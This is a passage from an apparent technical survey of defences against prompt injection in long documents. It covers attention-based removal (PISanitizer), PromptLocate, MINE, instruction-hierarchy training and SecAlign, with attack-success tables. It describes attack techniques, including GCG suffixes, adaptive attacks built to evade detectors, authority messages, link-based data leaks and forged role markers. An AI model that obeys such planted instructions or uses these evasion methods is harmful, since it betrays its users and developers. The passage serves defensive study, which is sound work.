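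Repeating the process handles documents that contain several planted instructions, since each pass deletes only one group. A long planted message with peaks far apart might also need more than one pass.

The value in step 3 combines many attention weights. If a layer has *H* heads, and *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*) is the weight that head *h* of layer *l* gives to token *k*, the token's score is

*s*ₖ = max over layers *l* of (1/*H*) Σ *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*), summed over the heads *h*.

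Taking the highest layer average avoids another form of dilution, because a planted instruction may stand out in only a few layers.

The threshold of 0.01 is strict for a long document. If the output token spread its attention evenly over 20,000 tokens, each would get 0.00005, so a token needs at least 200 times that to trigger a deletion. Each head's weights add up to 1, so fewer than 100 tokens in any one layer can exceed 0.01, however long the document is. This limits false alarms, which a windowed detector's threshold does not do in the same way.

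Geng and colleagues tested several of these choices on questions about Wikipedia passages. When they used the user's question in step 1 instead of the general instruction, the model's score on clean documents fell from 59 to 42 per cent. The helper then attended to the passages that answered the question, and the program deleted some of them. When they judged each token separately instead of grouping the peaks, either the score on clean documents fell to 54 per cent or, with a higher threshold, 16 per cent of attacks succeeded.

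### Results on long documents

The main tests used six tasks from LongBench, a long-document benchmark, with inputs of about 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Each task had 100 documents, and the planted instruction usually told the model to give a particular wrong answer. The main model was also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows results for the combined attack, which adds several phrases that earlier researchers used to make a model drop the user's task. The task scores use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

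| Task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PISanitizer | Task score, no attack | Task score under attack, no defence | Task score under attack, PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 92% | 0% | 32% | 15% | 31% |
| Questions across several articles | 66% | 1% | 59% | 24% | 59% |
| Summary of a government report | 97% | 0% | 34% | 3% | 34% |
| Summary of several news articles | 91% | 0% | 28% | 5% | 28% |
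| Next line of a program | 73% | 0% | 42% | 15% | 37% |
| Finding the passage that fits a summary | 27% | 1% | 100% | 67% | 98% |

PISanitizer deleted an average of 0.81 tokens from each clean document and did not change any task score. Under attack, scores recovered almost fully with PISanitizer on every task except code completion, where losing a few clean tokens probably matters more than in prose.

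PISanitizer removed 90 per cent of the planted tokens on average, and 80 per cent of the tokens it removed were planted. At those rates, it would delete 54 of the 60 planted tokens in the running example and about 13 clean ones. The remaining six planted tokens would rarely form a usable instruction.

The small helper also protected larger main models. With GPT-5 as the main model, the attack's success rate in code completion fell from 68 per cent to zero. GPT-5 resisted the attack without help in most other tasks, so there was little to improve.

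Geng and colleagues inserted each instruction at a random place and did not report separate results for the front, middle and end. Their averages still rule out a large unprotected area. If the middle third of a document had no protection, about 22 per cent of attacks on the multi-article questions would have succeeded, but only 1 per cent did. However, 100 random placements could miss a small weak area, such as the first or last sentence. Attention sinks should cause few false deletions, because the start of the input holds the helper's own instruction rather than the document.

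Document length also made little difference. The success rate fell from 66 to 1 per cent on documents of more than 8,000 words, much as it did on shorter ones.

Removing planted text from a document of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds on one graphics processor. For documents without planted text, the total time including the main model's answer rose only from 9.6 to 10.1 seconds.

### Are stronger instructions easier to remove?

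Geng and colleagues argue that their design puts the attacker in a dilemma, because the more strongly an instruction makes a model follow it, the more attention it should get from the helper and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it. Their results partly support this. The table averages three kinds of planted text over the six tasks.

| Planted text | Attack success, no defence | Planted tokens removed | Attack success, PISanitizer |
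|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 65% | 81% | 1.7% |
| Combined attack | 74% | 93% | 0.3% |
| Instruction with GCG tokens added | 95% | 96% | 0.7% |

PISanitizer removed a larger share of the tokens in stronger attacks. The plain instruction was the least effective attack without a defence, but it got past PISanitizer most often. The evidence that it got past more often is weak, because it rests on about ten successes in 600 attempts, compared with two and four for the other attacks.

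The argument also has a gap. An instruction's strength depends on how the main model responds to it alongside the user's task, but whether it is removed depends on how the helper responds to it under a different instruction. An attacker would escape the dilemma with text that strongly affects the main model but not the helper.

Geng and colleagues tried six adaptive attacks, most of which aimed at this gap or at the grouping of peaks. Three used wording or layout to avoid deletion. Without a defence, these three succeeded in 35 to 40 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent for the ordinary combined attack, so avoiding deletion made them weaker. With PISanitizer, they succeeded in 0 to 3 per cent. Another attack repeated the planted text at three random places, and PISanitizer reduced its success rate from 82 to 4 per cent.

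The remaining two used GCG to lower the helper's attention to the planted text. Both succeeded 62 per cent of the time without a defence, so they had lost little strength, but PISanitizer reduced their success rates to 0 and 4 per cent. Evidently GCG did not lower the attention enough. These results are weaker evidence for PISanitizer than they seem, because Geng and colleagues found that GCG struggled to pursue both goals at once, and a better search method might succeed. The tests also did not use several newer attack programs, listed by Liu and colleagues, that use reinforcement learning.

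In the adaptive tests, one model served as both helper and main model. The dilemma should be strongest in that case, because an instruction that works on the main model also works on the helper. An instruction that only a larger model would recognise and follow might get little attention from a small helper. Ordinary attacks on GPT-5, which were not designed to exploit this difference, did not get through this way.

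The argument also depends on attention weight, which is an incomplete measure of a token's influence, as the conflicting results for prefixes and suffixes showed.

### Useful instructions and false statements

PISanitizer looks for instructions, so it can also remove ones that the user wants the assistant to carry out. Geng and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated office and travel environment. With no attack, PISanitizer lowered the share of tasks completed from 82 to 71 per cent. They found that 11 of the 13 affected tasks depended on a legitimate instruction in the tool output, such as a request on a bill to pay a certain account.

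PISanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 48 to 3 per cent and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 40 to 67 per cent. An application could also use it to locate instructions without removing them, and ask the user to confirm any that involve a payment or other sensitive action.

The opposite problem is that PISanitizer is not designed to delete hostile text that contains no instruction. For example, a false statement that a certain software package is the best for a job can change the model's answer to a question about packages. In a test where the attacker planted both an instruction and some text for the instruction to work on, PISanitizer reduced the attack's success rate from 75 per cent to zero. The model's score on the user's task recovered only to 67 per cent, compared with 76 per cent without an attack, because much of the attacker's other text remained.

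### PromptLocate and its detector

PromptLocate works in three stages: detecting an attack, locating it and removing it. In the tests described here, the detector is DataSentinel, a language model trained to detect attacks. DataSentinel reads the document with a test instruction whose correct answer is known. If it fails to give that answer, it has presumably followed some other instruction, and the document counts as attacked. PromptLocate then uses a detector on segments of the document to find the planted text, and deletes it.

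If the detector misses an attack, the planted text stays in the document. If it flags a clean document, PromptLocate searches for planted text that isn't there and may delete useful text. In tests by Geng and colleagues, DataSentinel flagged every clean document, so any of them could have lost useful text this way.

Geng and colleagues compared four removal methods, PromptLocate, PISanitizer, PromptArmor and DataFilter, on the LongBench tasks. PromptArmor prompts a general model, here GPT-4o, to find and remove planted text. DataFilter is a model trained to reproduce the input without the planted text. The success rates are averages over the six tasks. The last two columns are for clean documents.

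| Defence | Combined attack succeeded | Attack with GCG tokens succeeded | Correct passage found | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 95% | 100% | 9.6 |
| PromptArmor | 56% | 92% | 100% | 10.8 |
| DataFilter | 21% | 20% | 33% | 15.9 |
| PromptLocate | 1% | 3% | 27% | 761 |
| PISanitizer | 0.3% | 0.7% | 100% | 10.1 |

PromptLocate stopped nearly all the attacks, but with it in place the model found the right passage in only 27 per cent of clean documents, compared with 100 per cent without a defence. PromptLocate was also extremely slow, because it has to classify many segments of a long document. DataFilter's designers intended it mainly for short inputs, which may explain its poor results.

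*LongPIBench* reports less favourable security results for PromptLocate. When the attack was the message from a supposed authority, the success rates were as follows:

| Task | Synthetic, no defence | Synthetic, PromptLocate | Real, no defence | Real, PromptLocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% | 56% | 100% | 87% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| Email summary | 97% | 45% | 100% | 23% |
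| Code review | 94% | 47% | 100% | 31% |

DataSentinel flagged every attacked paper, real or synthetic, yet the attack succeeded on more than half of the synthetic papers and most of the real ones. The failure must have come later, when PromptLocate selected the text to remove. PromptLocate also uses a detector to select that text, so a weak detector may still be the cause.

The wording of the attack may explain why PromptLocate did so much better in Geng and colleagues' study, which planted short commands to output a particular answer. The authority message for paper review is longer, and much of it praises the paper and describes its awards. If PromptLocate deletes the command but leaves the praise, the model may still give a high rating. *LongPIBench* did not include PISanitizer, which could have the same weakness.

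Liu and colleagues tested PromptLocate on papers of different lengths. Despite the defence, 13 per cent of attacks succeeded when the input was only the abstract, 19 per cent when it included two more sections, and 45 per cent when it was the full paper. On three earlier benchmarks with short inputs, the rate was zero.

The paper's tables give PromptLocate's success rate on the benchmark as 45 per cent, but its text gives 74. The tables are probably right, since the four results for synthetic documents average 45 per cent. The "full paper" figure is therefore apparently an average over all four tasks, like the corresponding figure with no defence. For paper review alone the rate was 56 per cent, so the like-for-like increase is probably from 13 to 56 per cent.

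### Classifying each token

Zhong, Miao and colleagues proposed a trained alternative called Rennervate in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (December 2025). It also relies on attention, but it measures the main model's attention while that model responds to the user's actual task. A small classifier learns which attention patterns indicate that a token belongs to a planted instruction, and which attention heads and response tokens are most informative. PISanitizer instead applies a fixed rule to one output token.

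The classifier scores each input token, and the program averages that score with the scores of neighbouring tokens to decide whether to mark the token. It then deletes the marked tokens. It reports an attack in the document if the longest unbroken run of marked tokens exceeds a set length. This rule resists dilution because a run of 60 marked tokens is equally long in an email and in a 20,000-token document, although more clean text gives more chances for a run of wrongly marked tokens.

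The printed algorithm seems to mishandle planted text at the end of a document. It records the length of a run of marked tokens only when it reaches an unmarked one, so a run that continues to the last token would not count towards the verdict. The program would still delete those tokens but label the document clean. One extra check after the last token would fix this, and the published code may already avoid the fault.

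Zhong and colleagues trained the classifier on a new set of 100,000 attacked inputs with labels for each token, covering five attack methods and 300 language tasks. They report that Rennervate outperformed 15 other defences on five models and six datasets, and that it worked on two kinds of attack absent from its training. Rennervate needs access to the main model's attention, so a developer who rents a closed model cannot use it. PISanitizer avoids this requirement by using a separate helper model, but the helper's attention is only a proxy for the main model's.

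### Keeping what the question needs

All these methods look for the hostile text. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) instead uses a filter that keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question and discards the rest, on the assumption that a planted instruction will usually be about something else.

MINE splits the document into sentences, merging very short ones, and runs each passage and the question through an embedding model. It then looks for a set of passages that maximises

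−½ log(1 − *c*²) − 0.4 × spread,

where *c* is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages, and the spread is the average squared distance of those passages from their own average. The first term rewards relevance. It is 0.51 when *c* is 0.8 and only 0.09 when *c* is 0.4. The second term penalises a passage that is unlike the others.

MINE cannot try every possible set of passages because there are too many, so it starts with equal weights for all passages and adjusts them in 20 steps. It keeps the passages with the highest weights, five from a short text or 40 from a long one, and puts the highest-weighted first. The main model then gets the question and those passages, with an instruction to answer only from them.

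The penalty on spread cut the attack success rate from 12 per cent to 0.5 per cent on short texts with a small Llama model. Simply keeping the passages most similar to the question let through 8 per cent of attacks on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.6 per cent for MINE.

Phan and colleagues built LC-Inj-SQuAD to measure the effect of length, starting from an existing set of short texts with questions and planted instructions. For each text, they kept the sentence containing the answer and had a language model expand the text before and after it without revealing the answer. Of 900 texts, 694 passed their checks. The long versions average 4,032 words, and each has a short counterpart with the same question and answer, which makes this a better-controlled test of length than comparing unrelated benchmarks.

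The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In each cell, the first number is the share of questions answered correctly and the second is the attack success rate. The ordinary results are averages over five attacks. The adaptive attacker knows MINE's algorithm and settings and plants text related to the document's subject at both ends.

| Defence | Ordinary, short | Ordinary, long | Adaptive, short | Adaptive, long |
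|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% / 70% | 30% / 76% | 14% / 90% | 3% / 99% |
| User's task repeated at the end | 68% / 29% | 70% / 25% | 80% / 16% | 59% / 40% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 69% / 0% | 72% / 0% | 6% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| MINE | 92% / 0.6% | 89% / 0.4% | 85% / 5% | 65% / 23% |

Length hardly affected MINE's performance against ordinary attacks, but under the adaptive attack its failures rose from 33 of the 694 short texts to 161 of the long ones. One likely reason is that MINE keeps 40 passages from a long text instead of five, so a planted passage no longer has to be among the five best matches. The filter ignores a passage's position, so the attacker gains nothing from choosing one end of the document over the other. Planting two passages, however, gives the attacker two chances of selection.

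MINE suits questions that a few sentences can answer. It would work badly on the running example, because a summary draws on the whole document. If passages averaged 20 words, the 15,000-word document would have about 750, and MINE would discard 710. A request for a summary also contains little about the document's subject for the filter to match. In other tasks the planted text may be highly relevant to the question, as when a brochure contains "Recommend this supplier" and the user asks which supplier to choose.

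Phan and colleagues note that their way of splitting text works poorly on code, tables and other structured data. They had to change it for tests on agents' tool outputs. With those changes, attacks succeeded in 2 per cent or less of the agent's valid runs, compared with over 96 per cent without a defence.

Another filter, SONAR, tests logical relations instead of similarity. It checks which sentences in the outside text agree with or contradict the developer's instructions, and removes those it identifies as malicious. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports that SONAR reduces attack success rates to near zero without running a second large language model.

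### Tests by other researchers

Most of these results come from people testing a method they designed. Jinyuan Jia is an author of PISanitizer, PromptLocate and *LongPIBench*, and all four *LongPIBench* authors also worked on PromptLocate. PromptLocate's poor results on *LongPIBench* are therefore not independent, but they are more credible because its designers had no reason to make it look bad.

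Phan and colleagues' comparison includes a removal method they call INDIRECT-PIA, which another group developed. It uses models trained on labelled attacks to detect planted instructions and remove them. In their tests, it stopped every attack on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in both short and long texts, but sometimes also removed the answer from the text.

The damage depended on the kind of attack. For four of the five ordinary attacks, the model answered 82 to 87 per cent of questions on long texts correctly after INDIRECT-PIA had removed the planted text. The fifth attack changes the subject gradually, as a conversation might, before giving its instruction. With that attack, accuracy fell to 20 per cent on long texts and 4 per cent on the short versions, apparently because there was no clear boundary between the document and the planted text and INDIRECT-PIA deleted both. The defence would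 have looked perfect if only attack success rates had been reported.

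## Training models to rank instructions by their source

A planted instruction does no harm if the model reads it and carries on with the user's task. A developer can therefore train the main model to treat commands inside a document as information, rather than deleting suspect text. The trained model needs no scanner and takes no longer to answer. But the training has to teach the model to recognise where an instruction came from, and a model can do well on its training examples by learning only where in the prompt planted instructions usually sit.

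### Authority from the message role

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) set out the ranking that much later work builds on. They compared the models of the time to a computer that gives every program full control of the machine. Their hierarchy gives system messages the most authority, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs.

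This ranking does not depend on token offset. If an application delivers the 20,000-token document as a tool output, the planted instruction has the lowest rank whether it begins on the first page or 15,000 tokens in, and whether the user's request comes before or after it. However, the model must still infer each token's role from the sequence it receives. Ye and colleagues found that later text looks less like a system message to the model, whatever its role tag, so position may affect the ranking in practice.

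Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the higher-ranked instructions, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. A model should follow aligned instructions. It should ignore misaligned ones if it can, and otherwise refuse. For example, a developer's car-sales assistant should answer in Spanish if a user asks it to, but should not become a gardening helper.

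The researchers generated training examples of aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction in a web search result as misaligned. A second model, which was rewarded for confusing the first, wrote the instructions planted in those results.

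This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract the system message by 63 per cent. It also improved the model's robustness to jailbreaks by over 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the trained model ignored or refused some harmless requests.

The simple rule for web pages cannot be right for every tool output, because the correct treatment depends on the user's task as well as the message's role. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email asking when a company will release its next product. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is only information. If the user wants the assistant to reply to them, the same question is a request to act on, unless a system message forbids sharing such details.

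Developers may also need more levels than Wallace and colleagues trained. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level hierarchy and notes that earlier published methods stopped at three or four.

### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (2024) introduced a method in which an ordinary program, called the front end, puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate marked parts of the input. The developer then trains a model to follow only instructions in the prompt part.

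*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) keeps the separation but changes the training. It starts from a public collection of instructions with good answers. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function and the data describes the task, checking whether a number is prime. A program then adds another instruction from the collection to the data, here a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The desirable response is the function, and the undesirable one is the answer about dinosaurs. Both answers are already in the collection, so nobody has to write attacks or label responses.

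StruQ trains only on the desirable response, by minimising

loss = −log *p*(desirable response | input).

A language model has an enormous number of possible outputs, so making one more probable need not make another much less probable. SecAlign therefore uses both responses, through a method called direct preference optimisation. Let Δ be the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The loss is

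loss = −log σ(*β* [Δ(desirable) − Δ(undesirable)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is 0.1. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the desirable response stays as probable as before and the undesirable one becomes about 500 million times less probable (a fall of 20 in log-probability), the loss drops to 0.13. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the undesirable response to −140, and SecAlign lowered it to −300.

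This made optimised attacks such as GCG much less successful. The table gives the success rate of the strongest such attack tested on each model.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign in these tests.

Both methods always put the training injection at the end of the data. In 90 per cent of SecAlign's examples, it is a plain added instruction, as in the dinosaur case. In the other 10 per cent, it follows a fake answer to the original task, which makes the task look finished. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues also put their test injections at the end, the position they report favours the attacker most. The results above therefore come from the position the models saw in training.

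### What varied placement changed

This placement caused a problem when some of the same researchers applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested it as an agent. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that training with injections at the end had taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. In one AgentDojo task, the system message contained several instructions, and the user then asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The user's request was the last instruction in the prompt, and the model returned an empty reply.

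The new method changed the placement of the injection, putting it at the end of the data in 45 per cent of training examples and at the start in another 45 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent were fake completions, which have to come at the end. The new method also replaced SecAlign's training answers, which came from an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with answers that the model itself gave before training.

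The table compares versions of the 70B model. WASP is a set of web-navigation tasks, and SEP tests whether a model separates instructions from data.

| | No defence | End only, own answers | Both ends, own answers | Both ends, old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| WASP tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% | 48.6% |
| AgentDojo attacks succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |
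| SEP attacks succeeded | 99.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

Varied placement made the model far more useful but not measurably more secure. The two versions trained on their own answers had the same attack success rate on SEP, and the end-only version had a slightly lower one on AgentDojo. That lower rate is weak evidence of better security, because the end-only version completed only 15.5 per cent of its own tasks and so had few chances to complete the attacker's.

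The model needed both changes. The last column shows that with injections at both ends but the old answers, it again completed only 15.5 per cent of AgentDojo tasks.

Only Llama-3.3-70B completed more AgentDojo tasks than its undefended version, rising from 59.8 to 84.5 per cent. On three other models, the same method lowered task completion by one to two percentage points. The researchers link Llama's improvement to fewer empty or endlessly repeated tool calls, but do not know why the training reduced them.

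Although the placement is described as randomised, the training put injected instructions only at the start or end of the data. A separate test of the middle used 11,000 news articles, each with 2 to 10 instructions blended in, all with the same goal. The defence cut the attack success rate from 52.9 per cent to zero, so it also worked at positions absent from training, at least in news articles.

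The trained models remain vulnerable to an attacker who can optimise against them. GCG succeeded 47 per cent of the time against the 70B version of Meta-SecAlign, down from 98 per cent without the defence, and 21 per cent of the time against the 8B version, down from 87 per cent. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues add that newer attacks based on search or reinforcement learning also succeed.

### A source label on every token

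These methods mark the source of a text only at its boundaries. A token on page ten of a document has no mark of its own, so the model has to carry the information from a role tag thousands of tokens earlier. *Instructional segment embeddings* deal with this by changing the model's architecture. A model normally begins by looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. With segment embeddings, it adds a second list that stands for the source:

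input for token *i* = embedding of the token + embedding of its source.

Every token of the document then has the same source label, which is as strong at token 15,000 as at token 15. This should help in a long document, but the model still has to learn what the label means from its training examples. If every planted instruction in those examples came last, the model could learn to ignore the last instruction and make little use of the label. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues could not compare SecAlign with this method because it had no official implementation.

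### Untrusted text in a trusted role

These methods all assume that the application gives each piece of text the correct role. In *Where You Inject Matters*, published on 7 May 2025, Helia Estévez of the security company NCC Group tested what happens when it does not. The later agent study by Guo and colleagues has the same title.

Her script simulated an assistant answering a user's question from supplied background text. The text contained an instruction to leak the conversation by encoding it in a web link. She ran the exchange 100 times with the text in each of three roles, and counted a success if the model printed a link containing information from the conversation. Her title refers to OpenAI models in general, but the published figures are only for GPT-4o-mini.

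| Role of the background text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| System | 86% |
| Assistant | 92% |
| User | 52% |

The difference between the system and assistant results could be chance, but the gap between either of them and the user result is far too large to be chance. Estévez attributes this gap to instruction-hierarchy training. That explains the system result but not the assistant result, because Wallace and colleagues rank a model's own outputs below the user's messages. Models may tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already, but Estévez's test does not examine the cause.

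Untrusted content in a trusted role thus gains that role's authority. If an application pastes a web page into the system message, the page's author gets the same standing as the developer. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training data alone would produce this effect, because the model obeys the content of higher-ranked roles in most recorded conversations. The paper treats correct role labelling as a security requirement and describes attacks that forge role markers inside tool outputs to make the text look more privileged.

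Estévez recommends keeping outside data in the user role and suggests that model developers add a separate role for data. Meta-SecAlign has one, called "input", and many models already have a tool role that should rank below the user. When Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues put outside text in a tool output on GPT-4o-mini, a common handwritten attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time. Their attack was different from Estévez's, so the gap between 1 and 52 per cent does not measure the role's effect, but the tool role still looks like a better default than the user role for fetched text.

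### Delimiters, repetition and Meta-SecAlign on long documents

An application can also try to separate trusted and untrusted text without training the model. It can put delimiters (visible markers) around the document, or repeat the user's task after the document, which developers call a sandwich prompt. Liu and colleagues tested both in *LongPIBench*, together with the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign, a further-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the message from a supposed authority as the attack, and the table gives its success rates on the synthetic documents.

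| Task | No defence, as printed | Delimiters | Task repeated | Meta-SecAlign 8B | Undefended Llama in the attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 97% | 90% | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Code review | 94% | 93% | 92% | 71% | 87% |
| Average | 98% | 96% | 96% | 78% | 89% |

The "as printed" column is from the paper's defence table, and the last column is from its separate attack table. The two should match because, according to the text, the defence tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Instead, the printed no-defence rates under attack are identical to Qwen3-8B's on all four tasks, while the rates without an attack match Llama's.

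The choice of baseline affects how effective Meta-SecAlign appears. It lowered the average attack success rate by 20 percentage points compared with the printed baseline, but by about 11 compared with the Llama model it was trained from. It is also unclear whether the two prompt defences helped. If they ran on Qwen, delimiters helped slightly, but if they ran on Llama, attacks on the email task succeeded more often with delimiters (90 per cent) than without them (70 per cent).

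On the real documents, Meta-SecAlign let through 42 per cent of attacks in the email task and 99 or 100 per cent in the other three. Without a defence, 42 per cent of attacks in the résumé task succeeded, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why the rate was so much higher with Meta-SecAlign.

The same defence had let through at most 1 per cent of attacks on three earlier benchmarks with short inputs. According to the text, this comparison used the combined attack throughout. But its *LongPIBench* averages equal those for the authority message, so differences in the attack's wording may account for some of the contrast.

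A better-controlled test kept the attack and the paper fixed and changed only how much of the paper the model received.

| Input | No defence | Delimiters | Task repeated | Meta-SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 91% | 90% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 91% | 93% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 96% | 96% | 78% |

As with PromptLocate, the "full paper" row appears to contain averages over all four tasks. For paper review alone, Meta-SecAlign's figure was 100 per cent, so the change was probably from complete protection to none. The wording of the attack cannot explain this change, because the defence resisted the same message in the abstract. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues chose short test inputs partly because they expected an injection to stand out more in them, which would favour the attacker, but short inputs turned out to be easier for a trained defence to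 handle.

Liu and colleagues note that they tested only the 8B model and that the 70B version might do better. They also acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of dilution and position, since a longer paper can also put the planted text much further from the user's task. An unfamiliar position is a less likely cause, because the planted text in the main experiments seems to have been near the end, where more than half of Meta-SecAlign's training injections were. However, the training examples were short, so the model had little practice at connecting a task to a planted instruction thousands of tokens away.

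For GPT models, *LongPIBench* put the task in the system message and the document in the user message. For Qwen models, it put both in one user message, so ranking by role could not have distinguished the task from the document.

### When the trusted instruction is far back

In a long conversation, many harmless messages can separate a developer's rule from a later request to break it. Kariyappa and Suh measured how this separation affects reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In their test cases, a system message sets a rule and a user message conflicts with it. They inserted 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between the two messages. The conflicting request always came last, so adding exchanges moved only the rule further from the model's reply.

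There were 541 cases about rules for the answer, such as a required format or a forbidden word, and 1,860 about safety, such as protecting a secret code. The models were Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Violations generally became more common as the gap grew, especially violations of the rules about format and wording.

Kariyappa and Suh then used a language model to find the first stage at which each failed case had gone wrong:

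- **Identification:** the written reasoning leaves out or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Resolution:** the reasoning includes the instructions but ranks them wrongly or misses the conflict.
- **Realisation:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the answer does not follow it.

With no inserted exchanges, Qwen's failures on the format and wording rules were mostly in resolution. As the distance increased, a growing share were in identification, so the model was losing track of the system instruction. Gemma's few failures shifted the same way. The pattern differed in the safety cases, where Qwen failed mainly in resolution and Claude mainly in realisation. In one realisation failure, the model wrote in its reasoning that the answer must not contain a secret code, then included the code in its answer as part of a paraphrase of the system message. These classifications assume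 that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which is not always true.

A simpler experiment suggests that the model still has access to the rule even when the rule doesn't affect its answer. The system message told Gemma to reply only in English, and the last user message asked for French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7 per cent of cases with one exchange between the two messages, and never with eight. But when the researchers asked whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, Gemma nearly always answered correctly at every distance.

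Two self-checks use this ability. In the input check, the model looks for a conflict in the conversation while writing its answer. If it finds one, the program discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. In the output check, the model finishes a draft, reviews it against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrites it if necessary.

The output check was more effective on the format and wording rules, reducing violations by 81 to 99 per cent on Gemma, Claude and GPT-5.3. Both checks were weaker against an adaptive attack, in which another model rewrote the request up to eight times after seeing the replies. The input check cut the attack success rate by 56 per cent on Gemma and 45 per cent on GPT-5.3, while the output check cut it by 49 and 30 per cent. The reductions on Claude were smaller.

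The two checks failed for different reasons. The input check had detected the conflict in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model broke the rule despite the warning. The output check usually failed because it accepted the bad draft. An application could run both checks, but Kariyappa and Suh do not report results for the combination.

The input check raised the median response time on Gemma by 17 per cent and the output check by 48 per cent. Gemma raised almost no false alarms on compatible requests, but Claude's output check raised them on 20.8 per cent of the compatible safety requests, so the checks need testing on each model.

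### Recent models on instructions in tool outputs

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is a broader comparison of how well recent models keep to the hierarchy without such checks. It tested 32 model configurations, five times each, on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. In some scenarios a user's request conflicts with a system instruction, and in others a tool output contains an instruction that the user never authorised. The table gives the share of cases in which the higher-ranked instruction prevailed. The last two columns split the tool scenarios into attempts to change the form of the answer and attempts to obtain information.

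| Model | System over user | User over tool | Tool tries to change format | Tool tries to obtain information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 38.0% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
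| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 49.8% | 80.3% |

Models usually resisted users' attempts to override the developer's rules better than they resisted tool instructions that conflicted with the user's task. Grok 4.20, for example, did well against users but not against tools. When models did resist tool instructions, they usually still did the user's work, fully or substantially completing the task in 96 per cent of a sample of 10,000 successful defences.

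Many models were better at resisting instructions to disclose something than instructions to change the language of the answer or add a line to it. Similarly, in tests by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, GPT-5 obeyed 0.2 per cent of the planted instructions on AgentDojo but 53 per cent of those on SEP, which ask for harmless extra tasks. Providers may train mainly against injections that would do obvious damage. Planted requests to recommend a supplier or give a high rating are closer to the harmless kind.

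Warning the model in the system message that tool outputs are untrusted raised average compliance in the tool scenarios from 63 to 76 per cent. The effect varied widely between models. With the most detailed warning, Grok 4.20 rose from 31 to 89 per cent, while Nova 2 Lite rose only from 32 to 35.

McCauley and colleagues always placed the planted text after the legitimate content in a tool output, and they wrote the attacks from fixed templates that did not adapt to the model. High scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence about other positions or about long documents. GPT-5.6, a later model than the GPT 5.4 in the table, still obeyed the authority message in most of the *LongPIBench* cases, although those cases also used different wording and a different message role.
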